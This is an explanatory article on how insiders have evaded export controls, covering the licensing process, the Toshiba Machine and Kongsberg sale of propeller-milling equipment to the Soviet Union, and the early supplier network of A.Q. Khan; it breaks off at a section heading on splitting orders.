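# How insiders have evaded export controls, from Toshiba-Kongsberg to AI chip smuggling

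## How export licensing works and whom it relies on

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software and technical knowledge can leave a country or pass to certain users abroad. They apply mainly to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have a military or weapons use. The permission is an export licence, which allows a seller to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use. Licensing officials seldom see the item or meet the buyer. They judge a sale largely from documents that the seller and buyer supply, so a dishonest person in a trusted role in the sale can get a genuine licence for a false transaction or make a licence seem unnecessary.

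The main cases span four decades. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with propeller-milling machines and their controllers, which led to criminal penalties in Japan. Suppliers in several countries equipped the secret nuclear network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who confessed on television in 2004. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder and a manager of the server maker Supermicro, and an outside broker, with sending AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* presents the contents of the indictment as allegations only.

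### Why states license dual-use goods instead of banning them

The basic reason for licensing exports is that the United States may want to refuse an item to an adversary but let an ally buy it, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. A ban would stop both sales and much harmless commerce. In 1989, Japan processed more than 320,000 applications for controlled goods, of which only about 2,000 concerned the communist destinations that Japan and its allies restricted. These figures come from the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the Japanese system about three years after the Toshiba case came to light.

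American law treats exporting as a privilege, whereas Japanese law treated it as a right that the state could limit only as far as necessary. In 1969 a Tokyo court held that the trade ministry had broken the law by refusing, on strategic grounds, to let 19 items go to an exhibition in China, because the statute then allowed refusals only for economic reasons. The ministry kept its policy, and exporters rarely challenged it. As Nomos describes it, the system relied on trust. The ministry expected truthful applications, and firms expected quick and fair decisions. At the start of fiscal 1987 the ministry had 40 people working on export licensing and strategic trade.

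A licence therefore depends on who will use the product and for what, as well as on the product itself. Officials cannot determine the user or the purpose by examining the goods.

### One sale in seven steps

Suppose a US manufacturer receives an order for servers containing AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100). The customer is a data-centre company in a country to which exporting such servers requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, decides whether to grant it.

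The manufacturer first classifies the server by comparing it with the official control list, which uses technical thresholds to define the items that need a licence. Each entry on the American list has a five-character code, such as 4A090 for computers containing advanced chips. BIS's instructions to exporters, *Classify your item*, list three ways to find the code: ask the maker, work it out in-house, or ask BIS for a ruling, which it gives within 14 days. The first two leave the judgement to industry. If the seller decides that a product falls below the threshold and needs no licence, it files no application, and licensing officers may never hear of the sale.

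The next step is the end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the item and for what. The end user may not be the buyer. The American rule, *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR, requires the signer to be an official of the consignee or purchaser who knows the facts personally and has authority over the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires this form only for a narrow range of military equipment, though it can demand it in other cases. For China, it generally asks for a separate end-user statement. The buyer supplies the facts, which the seller or embassy staff could check by visiting. The document proves little by itself. BIS instructions accept a printed letterhead but do not treat it as evidence of the signer's identity, the destination or the end use. One signed statement can support further applications for up to four years.

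The seller's own compliance staff then review the order for signs of trouble, which BIS calls red flags. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* gives examples such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The exporter has to inquire into any red flag. Otherwise, it has no general duty to "go behind" what the customer has told it, and may repeat the customer's account in its own filings. Compliance officers are the first people in the process with both a duty to be skeptical and the access to check, since they can question the sales team and inspect the customer's premises. But they work for the company that wants the sale, and much of what they know about the customer comes from the colleagues who found that customer.

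The government decides whether to grant a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days for an initial review, which includes confirming the stated classification, and may then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each has 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through interagency committees and can reach the president. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent on some inquiries. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

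Several agencies may review a sale, but they work largely from the same file. GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information it held. It also found that the BIS branch that reviews applications had 218 funded positions in fiscal 2024, one more than eleven years earlier. BIS can look beyond the file by consulting intelligence or ordering a pre-licence check, in which officials establish the recipient's identity and reliability before anything ships. It completed 54 of these checks in fiscal 2025, roughly one for every 560 applications, although the applications were counted by calendar year. Otherwise it must rely on the file. Under its regulation on applications, *Part 750*, BIS grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made". A licence that rests on a false representation is void from the day of issue, which helps prosecutors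 later more than it helps the licensing officer reviewing the application.

Before the servers leave, the exporter or its agent, often a freight forwarder, files an electronic customs declaration. It names the parties, describes the goods, and states their value and either the licence number or the reason no licence is needed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758*, whoever files the declaration is responsible for its accuracy unless they can show that they reasonably relied on information from others. If a forwarder copies the exporter's description, the exporter is still the only source for it. Customs officers can open a crate and compare the contents with the papers, but they may need an engineer to tell a controlled machine from a permitted one.

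The seller relies on receipts from carriers, warehouses and the consignee to confirm that the goods arrived. Some governments want firmer proof, and BIS's list of forms includes a delivery verification certificate, which foreign governments use to confirm that strategic goods bound for the United States reached the American importer. Even this certificate records only that the goods arrived, and they can be moved again soon afterward.

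The last step is post-shipment verification, in which government officers visit to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. It is the only step at which a government employee is supposed to see the goods in the user's possession. BIS analysts choose which shipments to check using trade records, licence files and intelligence, and officers, most of them stationed at US embassies and consulates, make the visits. The analysts then rate each result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A result is unverified if the officer could not complete the visit, for instance because the end user refused access or had vanished.

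Such visits are rare. BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for verification in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, out of about 9.35 million exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The larger figure covers exports of every kind, so the ratio understates how closely BIS watches sensitive items. But the auditors found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place and another 76 stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, analysts had not put the Chinese party on the bureau's watch list. The same office had reported in May 2026, after examining controls on Russia and Belarus, that BIS's methods for identifying high-risk shipments were also weak.

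### The agreements behind the lists

National control lists come mostly from agreements between governments, because a seller in one country can supply what another country has refused to sell. During the Cold War the forum was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist states until 1994. It met in Paris and had 16 members by September 1987. A White House statement from that month, now in the Reagan Library, gave its purpose as keeping militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. A Japanese firm that wanted to sell to a restricted destination first gave its own ministry a description of the item, its stated use and the end user. The ministry sent the case on to Paris if it needed CoCom's approval. The allies thus had a say in sensitive sales, but they relied on information that came from the exporter, and each member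 enforced the controls itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is looser. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information, but each government decides which licences to grant, and none can veto another's sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, sets common guidelines for nuclear exports. Since 1992 the guidelines have also covered dual-use equipment that could be used in a weapons programme.

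The controls on AI chips began as an American measure. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), BIS issued its first rule on advanced semiconductors and the equipment to make them in October 2022, revised it twice in 2023 and updated the technical specifications in 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but that May the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exports of these chips from the United States to China still need a licence, but BIS now reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes refusal when the same chips are exported to China from a third country.

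The new policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product before export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, the Chinese purchaser must also have compliance procedures that include screening its customers. The laboratory gives BIS an outside check on what the chip is, but BIS still relies on the purchaser to know who uses it. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers remote use of chips in foreign data centres and adds a licence requirement for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

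### Re-export and catch-all controls

American export controls still apply after goods leave the country. A re-export, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need a US licence, and so can a transfer to a new user within the same country. The rules also cover some products made entirely abroad with certain American technology or equipment. In the CoCom years, by contrast, Japan's authority over goods ended at its borders, although Nomos notes that the ministry sometimes made a licence conditional on a private contract in which the buyer promised not to resell without the seller's consent. In both systems the person holding the goods is the first to know where they have gone, but American prosecutors can charge someone for re-exporting or transferring them without a required licence.

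No list can name every item that a weapons programme might want, so governments also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the end user or end use is prohibited. In the United States, whether an exporter needs this licence often depends on what it knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople to keep customers from discussing the real use, and it can hold a company liable for what a single employee knew. Catch-all controls therefore cover a very wide range of goods but are rather easy to evade. An engineer can measure whether a listed machine exceeds its threshold, but examining an unlisted part won't show whether it needed a licence. The only evidence may be a conversation between a salesman and a customer, which both can keep quiet about.

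### Insiders, outsiders and what they can falsify

An insider is someone whose job gives them a trusted role in the sale or in controlling it. The most obvious insiders are the seller's employees and officers, who write the technical description, vouch for the customer and know what the compliance team will ask. Contractors and suppliers, such as a forwarder who files the declaration or a workshop that makes components to order, have narrower access but handle the goods and the papers directly. State officials can also be insiders. A licensing officer can approve an application that should be refused, and a customs officer can let an illegal shipment through or warn the people behind it.

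An outsider who deceives an honest seller is in a weaker position than an insider. The buyer may sign a false end-use statement or set up a pass-through company, a firm that buys in its own name to send the goods on to a hidden buyer. But the seller's staff can still notice that the order makes no sense, and the red-flag system exists for that situation. The system works much less well when the person answering the compliance team's questions already knows the truth. Employees may also deceive others in their own firm. In the Supermicro indictment, the Justice Department alleges that company insiders and the outside broker together deceived the manufacturer's own compliance team.

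Insiders and outsiders can lie about the item, its purpose, its buyer or its present location. A false description of the item causes it to be misclassified and can make a licence seem unnecessary, but it leaves physical evidence, because an engineer with access to the machine can compare it with the paperwork. A false purpose leaves less physical evidence, because the equipment may be exactly what the invoice describes. Only the buyer's plans or a later visit to the plant would then reveal the lie.

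Participants who name a false buyer may still describe the product, and even its general use, truthfully. A false buyer is especially useful when a product needs a licence for one country but not for its neighbour, because a licensing officer doesn't review a sale to a pass-through company in the neighbouring country. Finally, participants lie about where an item is now to get through an inspection after diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user or place other than the one declared. This lie often follows from a false buyer, because once the goods have gone to the hidden customer, participants must give an officer who asks to see them an excuse or show the officer something that looks like them.

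## Misdescribing the machine: Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ships' propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, agreed to supply the computers to control them. CoCom's rules barred both sales. The two firms truthfully told their governments that the goods were going to Leningrad, but described the goods as much simpler models that fell outside the controls.

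No Japanese court tried that sale, because the country's three-year limit on prosecution had run out before the police made arrests. The criminal case covered only some parts and software that Toshiba Machine sent in 1984. *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (Tokyo District Court, 1988) nevertheless describes the earlier sale at length, because the judges regarded it as inseparable from the 1984 shipments. Much of the other evidence comes from an investigation by Toshiba's own lawyers and from a Norwegian police inquiry.

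### How the sale came about

Toshiba Machine began exporting to communist countries in 1975, after the oil shock cut demand for machine tools elsewhere. Within a year it had a dedicated plan, the "SR Project", named for the initials of the Soviet Union and Romania. The court noted that these customers were attractive because their planned economies placed steady orders, the state paid reliably, and the buyers asked for less service afterwards.

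In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet offer to buy advanced milling machines, then saw a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently take the order. This account comes from Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises a report by Mudge Rose, a Manhattan law firm that Toshiba Corporation hired to investigate the affair. When Soviet officials hinted at another order in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the head of export sales to do whatever it took to win it.

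The approach came through Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade body that King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes as linked to the KGB. Tekmashimport first contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) dates this contact to early 1980. The Norwegian historian Olav Wicken puts it in autumn 1979 in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), which draws on published material, including the findings of the Norwegian police. Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, who later exposed the deal, found Toshiba Machine, which sent a manager, Ryuzo Hayashi, to negotiate.

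Wako Koeki was a poor choice to handle the export, because it traded with Vietnam and export-control officials were already watching it. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, took over the dealings with the Soviet buyer. According to Wrubel, Toshiba Machine admitted using C. Itoh to avoid suspicion. The choice seems to have worked, since the Tokyo judges later found that ministry officials had been too ready to trust a big trading company. The Mudge Rose investigators concluded that Wako Koeki knew about the deception and that C. Itoh apparently did not.

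The Soviet negotiators insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg and that both firms supply equipment of a quality that CoCom did not allow. Wicken could not explain why they insisted on Kongsberg, though the company had recently begun delivering a very large order to a Soviet factory at Volgodonsk. The Tokyo court found that Soviet officials had also proposed the procedure for getting around the rules and that Kongsberg "actively cooperated".

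Five contracts followed in 1981, according to a US senator's statement that Wrubel cites. Tekmashimport ordered four milling machines through C. Itoh, with service and spare parts for five years. It contracted separately with Kongsberg's trading arm for the numerical controllers and their servicing. Kongsberg also agreed with Toshiba Machine to deliver the controllers to Japan, so that Toshiba Machine could install them before shipment. In the last two contracts, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee. Kongsberg's contract with Tekmashimport, signed on 24 April, was worth about $2 million, while the machines sold for roughly $17.4 million.

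According to MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal*, Toshiba Machine supplied the equipment from December 1982, while Wicken dates the deliveries to 1983 and the first half of 1984. Two machines were in place at Leningrad's Baltic shipyard by the end of 1983. For the installation, engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over eighteen months, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Meanwhile, Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union four smaller propeller-milling machines for $10.7 million, apparently without Kongsberg's help.

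The Soviet engineers then complained about the big machines, and Toshiba Machine had to supply parts and modified software. In June 1984 it shipped twelve cutter heads from Yokohama. In July an employee of another trading house, Mitsui, who knew nothing of the circumstances, carried the programs and manuals on the first part of their journey to Wako Koeki's Moscow office. There, one of the conspirators handed them to a shipyard employee. Toshiba Machine never asked the ministry to approve these items, rather than disguising them, and the 1988 convictions rest on that omission.

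### Two axes or nine

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. Each axis is one way the machine can move the tool or the workpiece, either along a line or around a pivot. A computer called the numerical controller directs these movements, and its most important limit is how many axes it can move at once. A machine that drills holes in a plate needs to move only two axes at once to position the drill, and can then lower it.

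A propeller blade is much harder to cut because its surface twists and curves continuously. To follow the surface, the cutter must move in three dimensions while tilting in two directions, which takes five axes moving together. A simpler machine leaves ridges that someone must grind away by hand, which is less exact. Navies wanted five-axis machines for submarine propellers because smoother, more accurate blades make less noise in the water.

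Toshiba Machine sold the MBP-110, a model with nine axes. The Tokyo judges explained that it had nine because it was in effect two five-axis machines that shared one axis. It stood two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. Wicken gives its weight as 100 to 120 tonnes. King's College London gives more than 220,000 kilograms, which is probably a mistake for pounds, since 220,000 pounds is almost exactly 100 tonnes.

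CoCom didn't publish its lists, so Wicken reconstructs the limits on numerical controllers from the American list of 1985 and assumes that earlier versions were broadly similar. Firms could sell the Soviet bloc controllers that had fixed circuits rather than a programmable computer and could coordinate no more than two axes at once. The list also limited precision and the length of the axes. Governments could grant exceptions for three-axis controllers and commonly did so, but five axes were well beyond what they would allow.

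The number of axes depended largely on the controller, a small part of a very large machine. With a two-axis controller attached, the same frame could pass as a permitted product. The sellers used this to disguise the machines. It is also why the Norwegian firm mattered so much to the sale, even though it earned only about a tenth of the money.

### What the firms declared

On 19 May 1981, less than four weeks after Kongsberg signed its contract, Toshiba Machine asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for permission to ship a machine called the TDP 70/110. Toshiba Machine's sales brochures listed no such model. The table compares what the two firms sold with what they told their governments.

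| Seller | What it sold | What it declared |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, first sale | Four MBP-110 propeller-milling machines, nine axes, about $17.4 million | Model TDP 70/110, a two-axis boring and drilling machine for an electric power utility in Leningrad |
| Kongsberg | Controllers for nine axes, with programming equipment, about $2 million | The permitted two-axis NC2000, labelled "spare parts", for simpler machinery at a civilian site in Leningrad |
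| Toshiba Machine, second sale | Four MF-series propeller-milling machines, five axes, $10.7 million | Drilling machines |

The Tokyo court describes the document that MITI gave Toshiba Machine as a certificate stating that the machine did not fall under the controls at all. Many accounts call it an export licence. The certificate appears to be what the Nomos Corporation calls a Certificate of Non-Conformity. An exporter could request one to show that an item was outside the CoCom embargo. It was valid for three years and was used mainly to speed goods through customs.

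MITI would have had to send an honest application on to CoCom in Paris, where any other member could have objected. Toshiba Machine avoided that review by declaring two axes instead of nine. The false story about a power utility probably mattered less, because a machine below the threshold could go to almost any civilian buyer.

The deception was partly physical. The judges found that the company had attached a two-axis control to the machine for export and had secretly designed another control device for conversion and installation in the Soviet Union. In The Christian Science Monitor's account, *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg altered the machines to a lower standard, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. A customs officer who opened the crates might therefore have found a controller that matched the paperwork, and would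 have detected the deception only by recognising that the machine could do far more than its controller allowed.

Toshiba Machine also hid the sale from people in its own factory. When Soviet officials came to see the machines working, engineers demonstrated the simple functions during the day and showed them the rest after the plant had emptied. Mudge Rose reported that the company had also split the income from one shipment between two half-year periods so that the jump in sales would attract less attention.

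Kongsberg had an easier task, because one model name covered both legal and illegal versions of its controller. The company's main product, the CNC2000, contained a programmable computer and could not go to the Soviet bloc. In 1977 Kongsberg therefore introduced the NC2000 for eastern customers. That August it gave the Trade Ministry a list of its export products, with a note that the embargo did not cover the NC2000. In later applications it referred to this list and left out the number of axes. Kongsberg built NC2000s for two, three, four, five and nine axes, so an official who read only the name could not tell which version it was exporting.

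### Who approved the sale and who knew

The most detailed account of Toshiba Machine's internal decisions comes from Mudge Rose, which investigated alongside a Japanese law firm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the investigators found that a small group of top officials decided on the sale and arranged for false reports to the government. Donald Zoeller, the Mudge Rose partner in charge, said approval came from "the highest level of Toshiba Machine Corporation". The investigators also found that no employee of the parent company took part in the sales or knew of them.

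Toshiba Corporation paid for this report while Congress was considering a ban on its products. By various estimates, the ban could cost the company between $2.3 billion and $4 billion a year in American sales. Mudge Rose was already representing Toshiba when Stars and Stripes (1987) covered the dispute in July 1987, about two months before the firm presented its findings. Toshiba's defence was that it should not suffer for what a subsidiary had done without its knowledge. A report that blamed the top of the subsidiary and nobody above it supported that defence, so Mudge Rose's frankness about Toshiba Machine is little evidence of the firm's independence.

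The report's finding about Toshiba Machine's executives is better supported than its finding that the parent company did not know. The Tokyo judges also concluded that Toshiba Machine had gone ahead "with the consent and instructions of the executives" and had overridden people inside the firm who objected. They were not trying the parent company and made no finding that it was unaware of the sales. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), written by an unnamed CIA officer for the agency's journal, reports that American intelligence had found strong but inconclusive evidence against the parent in other transfers, involving microelectronics for Eastern Europe. The Japanese government denied any wrongdoing by Toshiba Corporation. Even if the suspicion was right, it would not show that the parent knew about the propeller machines.

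The two men the court convicted had not made the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* names them as Hayashi, on the production side, and Hiroaki Tanimura, who had worked in overseas sales. Both said they had not known that the cutter heads and software needed approval. The judges didn't believe them, since both had known from the start that exporting the machines themselves broke the rules, but accepted that neither had sought personal gain. Tanimura had been worried about falling Soviet orders. Hayashi had disliked the plan and joined in the technical work on his boss's instructions, though if Wicken is right that he negotiated the contract in Moscow, his part was larger than that. The judges said it would be unfair to punish only these two while others involved merely left their jobs.

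Some employees justified the sale by saying that other countries were breaking the rules too. They had reason to think so, because Toshiba Machine's staff saw French machines at the Baltic shipyard when they went to install their equipment there in 1983. One was milling what they described as a "very twisted propeller".

The central figure at Kongsberg was Bernard John Green, a British sales manager who ran the department for trade with communist states. He led the negotiations and signed the export applications sent to the Trade Ministry in 1982. Norwegian police charged him with giving the ministry false information. Green said publicly that Kongsberg would not have won the order if it had obeyed CoCom's rules, and he called the equipment somewhat outdated and of minimal military value.

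It is harder to say who else at Kongsberg knew. The company was reorganising its Data Division, which made the controllers, when the applications went in. The division's old head had left, and the police concluded that the new one was unaware of the falsifications. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, so the police could charge only people connected with the false statements. The number of defendants, one at first and three by October 1987, is therefore a poor guide to how many people knew. Wicken thinks that Green's department and the technicians who did the work in Leningrad must have known, and that the division's managers may have. King's College London adds that Kongsberg's ties to the state made investigators reluctant to look further.

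The Data Division had a strong motive, because it had hardly ever made a profit and the company was considering closing it. A Norwegian prosecutor said in June 1987 that the division had taken the contract to save itself. Wicken also points to Kongsberg's salesmen, who spent more than 100 days a year in Eastern Europe and were engineers by training, like their Soviet customers. Many Norwegian engineers regarded CoCom's rules as incomprehensible, or as a way for American companies to hold back their competitors. Wicken suggests that the salesmen felt torn between the rules and the customers they had come to know, but admits that this is speculation.

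### Why MITI did not notice

MITI had few people to examine a large number of applications. Wrubel counts 34 inspectors for CoCom matters in 1987, and Nomos gives a similar figure of 40 for licensing and strategic trade staff. Norway had six officials for the same work, while the US Commerce Department had 488 in its licensing office alone. Figures for MITI's caseload in 1981 are hard to find. If it was close to the 320,000 applications of 1989, a staff of 40 would have had to handle about 8,000 each a year, or more than 30 every working day. This is a rough estimate, since trade grew during the decade and some of the 40 had other duties.

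Staff numbers were only part of the problem. The Tokyo judges found that MITI's officials assumed applications were truthful except in special cases, and that Toshiba Machine took advantage of this. Its application gave them little reason to treat the case as special. One of Japan's leading toolmakers, working with a famous trading house, was asking for a formal ruling that its machine was two-axis. MITI also decided such questions without review by any other department. The Foreign Ministry, which represented Japan at CoCom, had no formal role in licensing.

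An official could have asked for the company's catalogue, which listed the MBP-110, at $4 million to $5 million apiece, but not the TDP 70/110. Asking Norway about the controllers would have been less useful, because Kongsberg was also falsely claiming two axes, which supported Toshiba Machine's description. Customs inspection offered little protection in either country. Wicken notes that no Western customs service at the time was equipped to check such goods physically, and that officials in practice relied on the companies and examined their papers.

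MITI kept trusting Toshiba Machine even after it had reason to doubt the company. When the United States raised the matter in 1986, Tokyo rejected the complaint partly on the basis of information from Toshiba, according to the CIA officer's chronology. MITI's inquiry that year failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. When the ministry asked again in 1987, the company gave it more false statements, this time stamped with the president's seal. The company's representative director had changed in June 1983, between the original sale and these denials, so the deception continued under new leadership. It ended after the police seized papers and diaries and questioned employees, in one case for 22 days.

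Wrubel also cites Japanese and American press reports from 1987 that MITI staff may have advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around CoCom's rules, and that a MITI memo described ways to do it. According to Wrubel's summary, the memo explained how CoCom's procedures applied and which points needed attention. That summary could describe ordinary guidance to an exporter as easily as complicity. The judges, however, took the view that the company had exploited the officials.

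### Kongsberg's other customers

In October 1987 the Norwegian police published the results of a seven-month investigation into Kongsberg's exports. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported their finding that the company had sold about 140 controllers to the Soviet Union over roughly ten years, most of them through toolmakers in other countries. The toolmakers attached the controllers to their own machines and re-exported them. The police suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, as well as Toshiba Machine. A US State Department spokeswoman said the findings showed a "durable and well-established pattern" of Western firms helping the Soviet Union to acquire military technology.

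The total makes the pattern look worse than it was. The police figures cover 141 controllers and count 112 of them as violations. Wicken explains that the other 29 were the only ones limited to two axes, so the police had classed every controller with more than two axes as a violation. This was correct on a strict reading of the rules, but it grouped very different sales together.

Kongsberg had sold 32 of the controllers by 1976, while CoCom's members still disagreed about whether the rules covered computer-based controls. France thought its own machines weren't covered, and Norway hadn't yet begun to require the proper import certificates. The police said Kongsberg deserved no blame for these sales. Kongsberg later sold another 55 controllers, which had three axes. Governments usually permitted such sales if a firm asked, but Kongsberg never did. Some employees told the police they thought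 the company had a general permit, but the police found no sign of one. Seven more controllers had four axes, although witnesses said Kongsberg had fitted them to machines that could use only three.

That leaves 17 controllers that went clearly beyond anything CoCom would have accepted. Three were CNC2000s, which Kongsberg sold to the Volgodonsk factory from 1978, together with a repair shop. The police thought it likely, but could not prove, that the shop had enabled Soviet engineers to upgrade simpler models. Ten were five-axis controllers for machines made by the French company Forest Line, and the last four were the nine-axis controllers for Toshiba Machine. Wicken has no doubt that the Data Division deliberately deceived the Norwegian authorities in these sales. (Wicken's categories add up to 140, one short of the police total.)

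The police had good evidence of what Kongsberg shipped but much less against the foreign companies, including what each European toolmaker knew or told its government. By the time the police reported, only West Germany had agreed to cooperate with them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, and Japan had not let them interview several people involved. Officials at Norway's Trade Ministry had destroyed many of the documents. The managing director of the French firms' successor told reporters he knew of no such transactions by its predecessors but did not rule them out.

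The Toshiba Machine sale was unusually large. In a little over two years after tightening enforcement in 1982, American authorities uncovered 2,851 attempts to export high technology illegally from the United States, worth $177 million in total, or about $62,000 each. The four MBP-110s alone cost some 280 times that average. The sellers were also unusual. Most of the known smugglers were individuals in small firms who sought personal profit and often sent goods through third countries. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were large, established manufacturers that made no exceptional profit on the deal and declared its real destination.

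Kongsberg used the same method in another deal. Between 1981 and 1983, while it was dealing with Toshiba Machine, it contracted to supply the ten five-axis controllers for Forest Line's machines, and it gave the Norwegian Trade Ministry false information about those too.

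## Misdescribing the purpose: the suppliers of the A.Q. Khan network

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg lied about what their goods were. The companies that supplied Abdul Qadeer Khan more often invoiced their goods accurately, as pumps, tubes or machined pieces of aluminium, for example, while someone in the supply chain lied about what the goods were for. The stated use might be a refinery, a water-treatment plant or the oil industry, but the goods were used in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Centrifuge plants make fuel for power stations but can also make material for bombs.

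Khan began buying enrichment technology for Pakistan's own programme in the mid-1970s, using state money. Later he and his business partners sold the same technology to other countries, including Libya. Few of the people involved have faced a full trial. Much of the evidence comes from guilty pleas, suspects' statements to police, and researchers who obtained the network's papers.

### Khan at FDO

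In May 1972 Khan took a job at FDO, a technical consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO worked for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He visited its plant at Almelo within a week, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

FDO was able to employ Khan by playing down what he would do there. Under Urenco's rules, a joint committee of the three governments had to approve anyone from another country who would see its classified work. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010), FDO avoided the committee by describing the job as metallurgical research and "estimating" that Khan would see only less sensitive information. His supporters at the firm added that he hoped to settle in the West. A secret Dutch report of 1979 found it "highly unlikely" that the economics ministry would have approved his employment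 if FDO had applied properly.

Once Khan was inside, nobody enforced the limits. He read German, and in 1974 FDO assigned him to translate some of its many German centrifuge documents. That took him to the "brain box", a temporary building beside the Almelo plant that held classified designs. He also took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them although she had no clearance. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, adds that people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area and that he asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. Albright says Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, whereas according to the British file he was cleared to "secret" at some point without the joint committee's knowledge.

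Albright believes that Khan obtained detailed designs of Dutch and German centrifuges and that Pakistan's first two models were copies of them. Khan denied passing documents to Pakistan. The official Dutch inquiry could not establish beyond dispute that he had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, according to a passage from its published version quoted by the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. SpaceWar reports that a Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of stealing enrichment secrets, but that the verdict was overturned on a technicality two years later. The similarity between the machines is better evidence than any of these proceedings, and in 2004 the Dutch government acknowledged "indications" that Urenco technology had reached Pakistan and three other countries.

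It is still unclear when Khan started. He said it was in September 1974, when he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help after India's nuclear test. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier, and some evidence supports this. A UCN employee who visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974 found that Khan had already been making enquiries there, and wondered whether FDO had a centrifuge project of its own.

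### The supplier list and the first orders

Pakistan needed suppliers as well as designs. Khan later wrote that its industry could not make many of the parts, and that the project would have collapsed early if it had tried. Urenco itself relied on specialist contractors across Europe, and Khan's work took him to several of them. He therefore knew which firms made which parts and some of the people to ask. He called his contacts with the manufacturers "an invaluable asset." Albright reports that Khan passed lists of suppliers to S.A. Butt, who ran the buying from Pakistan's embassy in Brussels.

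This knowledge was arguably more useful than the drawings to someone trying to evade export controls. A firm that had already made a part for Urenco knew how to make it and was used to getting such orders from respectable customers.

The first orders went badly because the suppliers recognised what Pakistan wanted. In August 1975 Butt telephoned Emerson Electric, claimed to work for a well-known Belgian nuclear company, and asked about a power-supply unit. A Dutch firm had developed that type specifically for Urenco, and the Belgian company had no known use for it. Emerson became suspicious, and word reached UCN. That autumn a French company received an order from the Pakistani embassy and saw that it drew on a particular UCN report. UCN officials also overheard Khan asking suppliers odd questions at a trade fair in Basel. FDO moved him to less sensitive work, and on 15 December he left for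 Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday. He resigned by letter the next month.

Khan kept using his Dutch contacts from Pakistan. In January 1976 his wife returned to see Frits Veerman, who had worked closely with him at FDO. In a letter, Khan asked Veerman to empty his filing cabinet for her and to give her the home address of an expert in mass-producing centrifuge parts. Veerman refused, but later learned that Khan had reached the expert anyway. Through other approaches, Pakistan obtained more than 6,000 special steel tubes from the Netherlands, and Khan visited the factory that made them. *Part 1* puts the number at 6,200, while a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, *The Khan Affair* (1980), gives 6,500.

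### Splitting the orders

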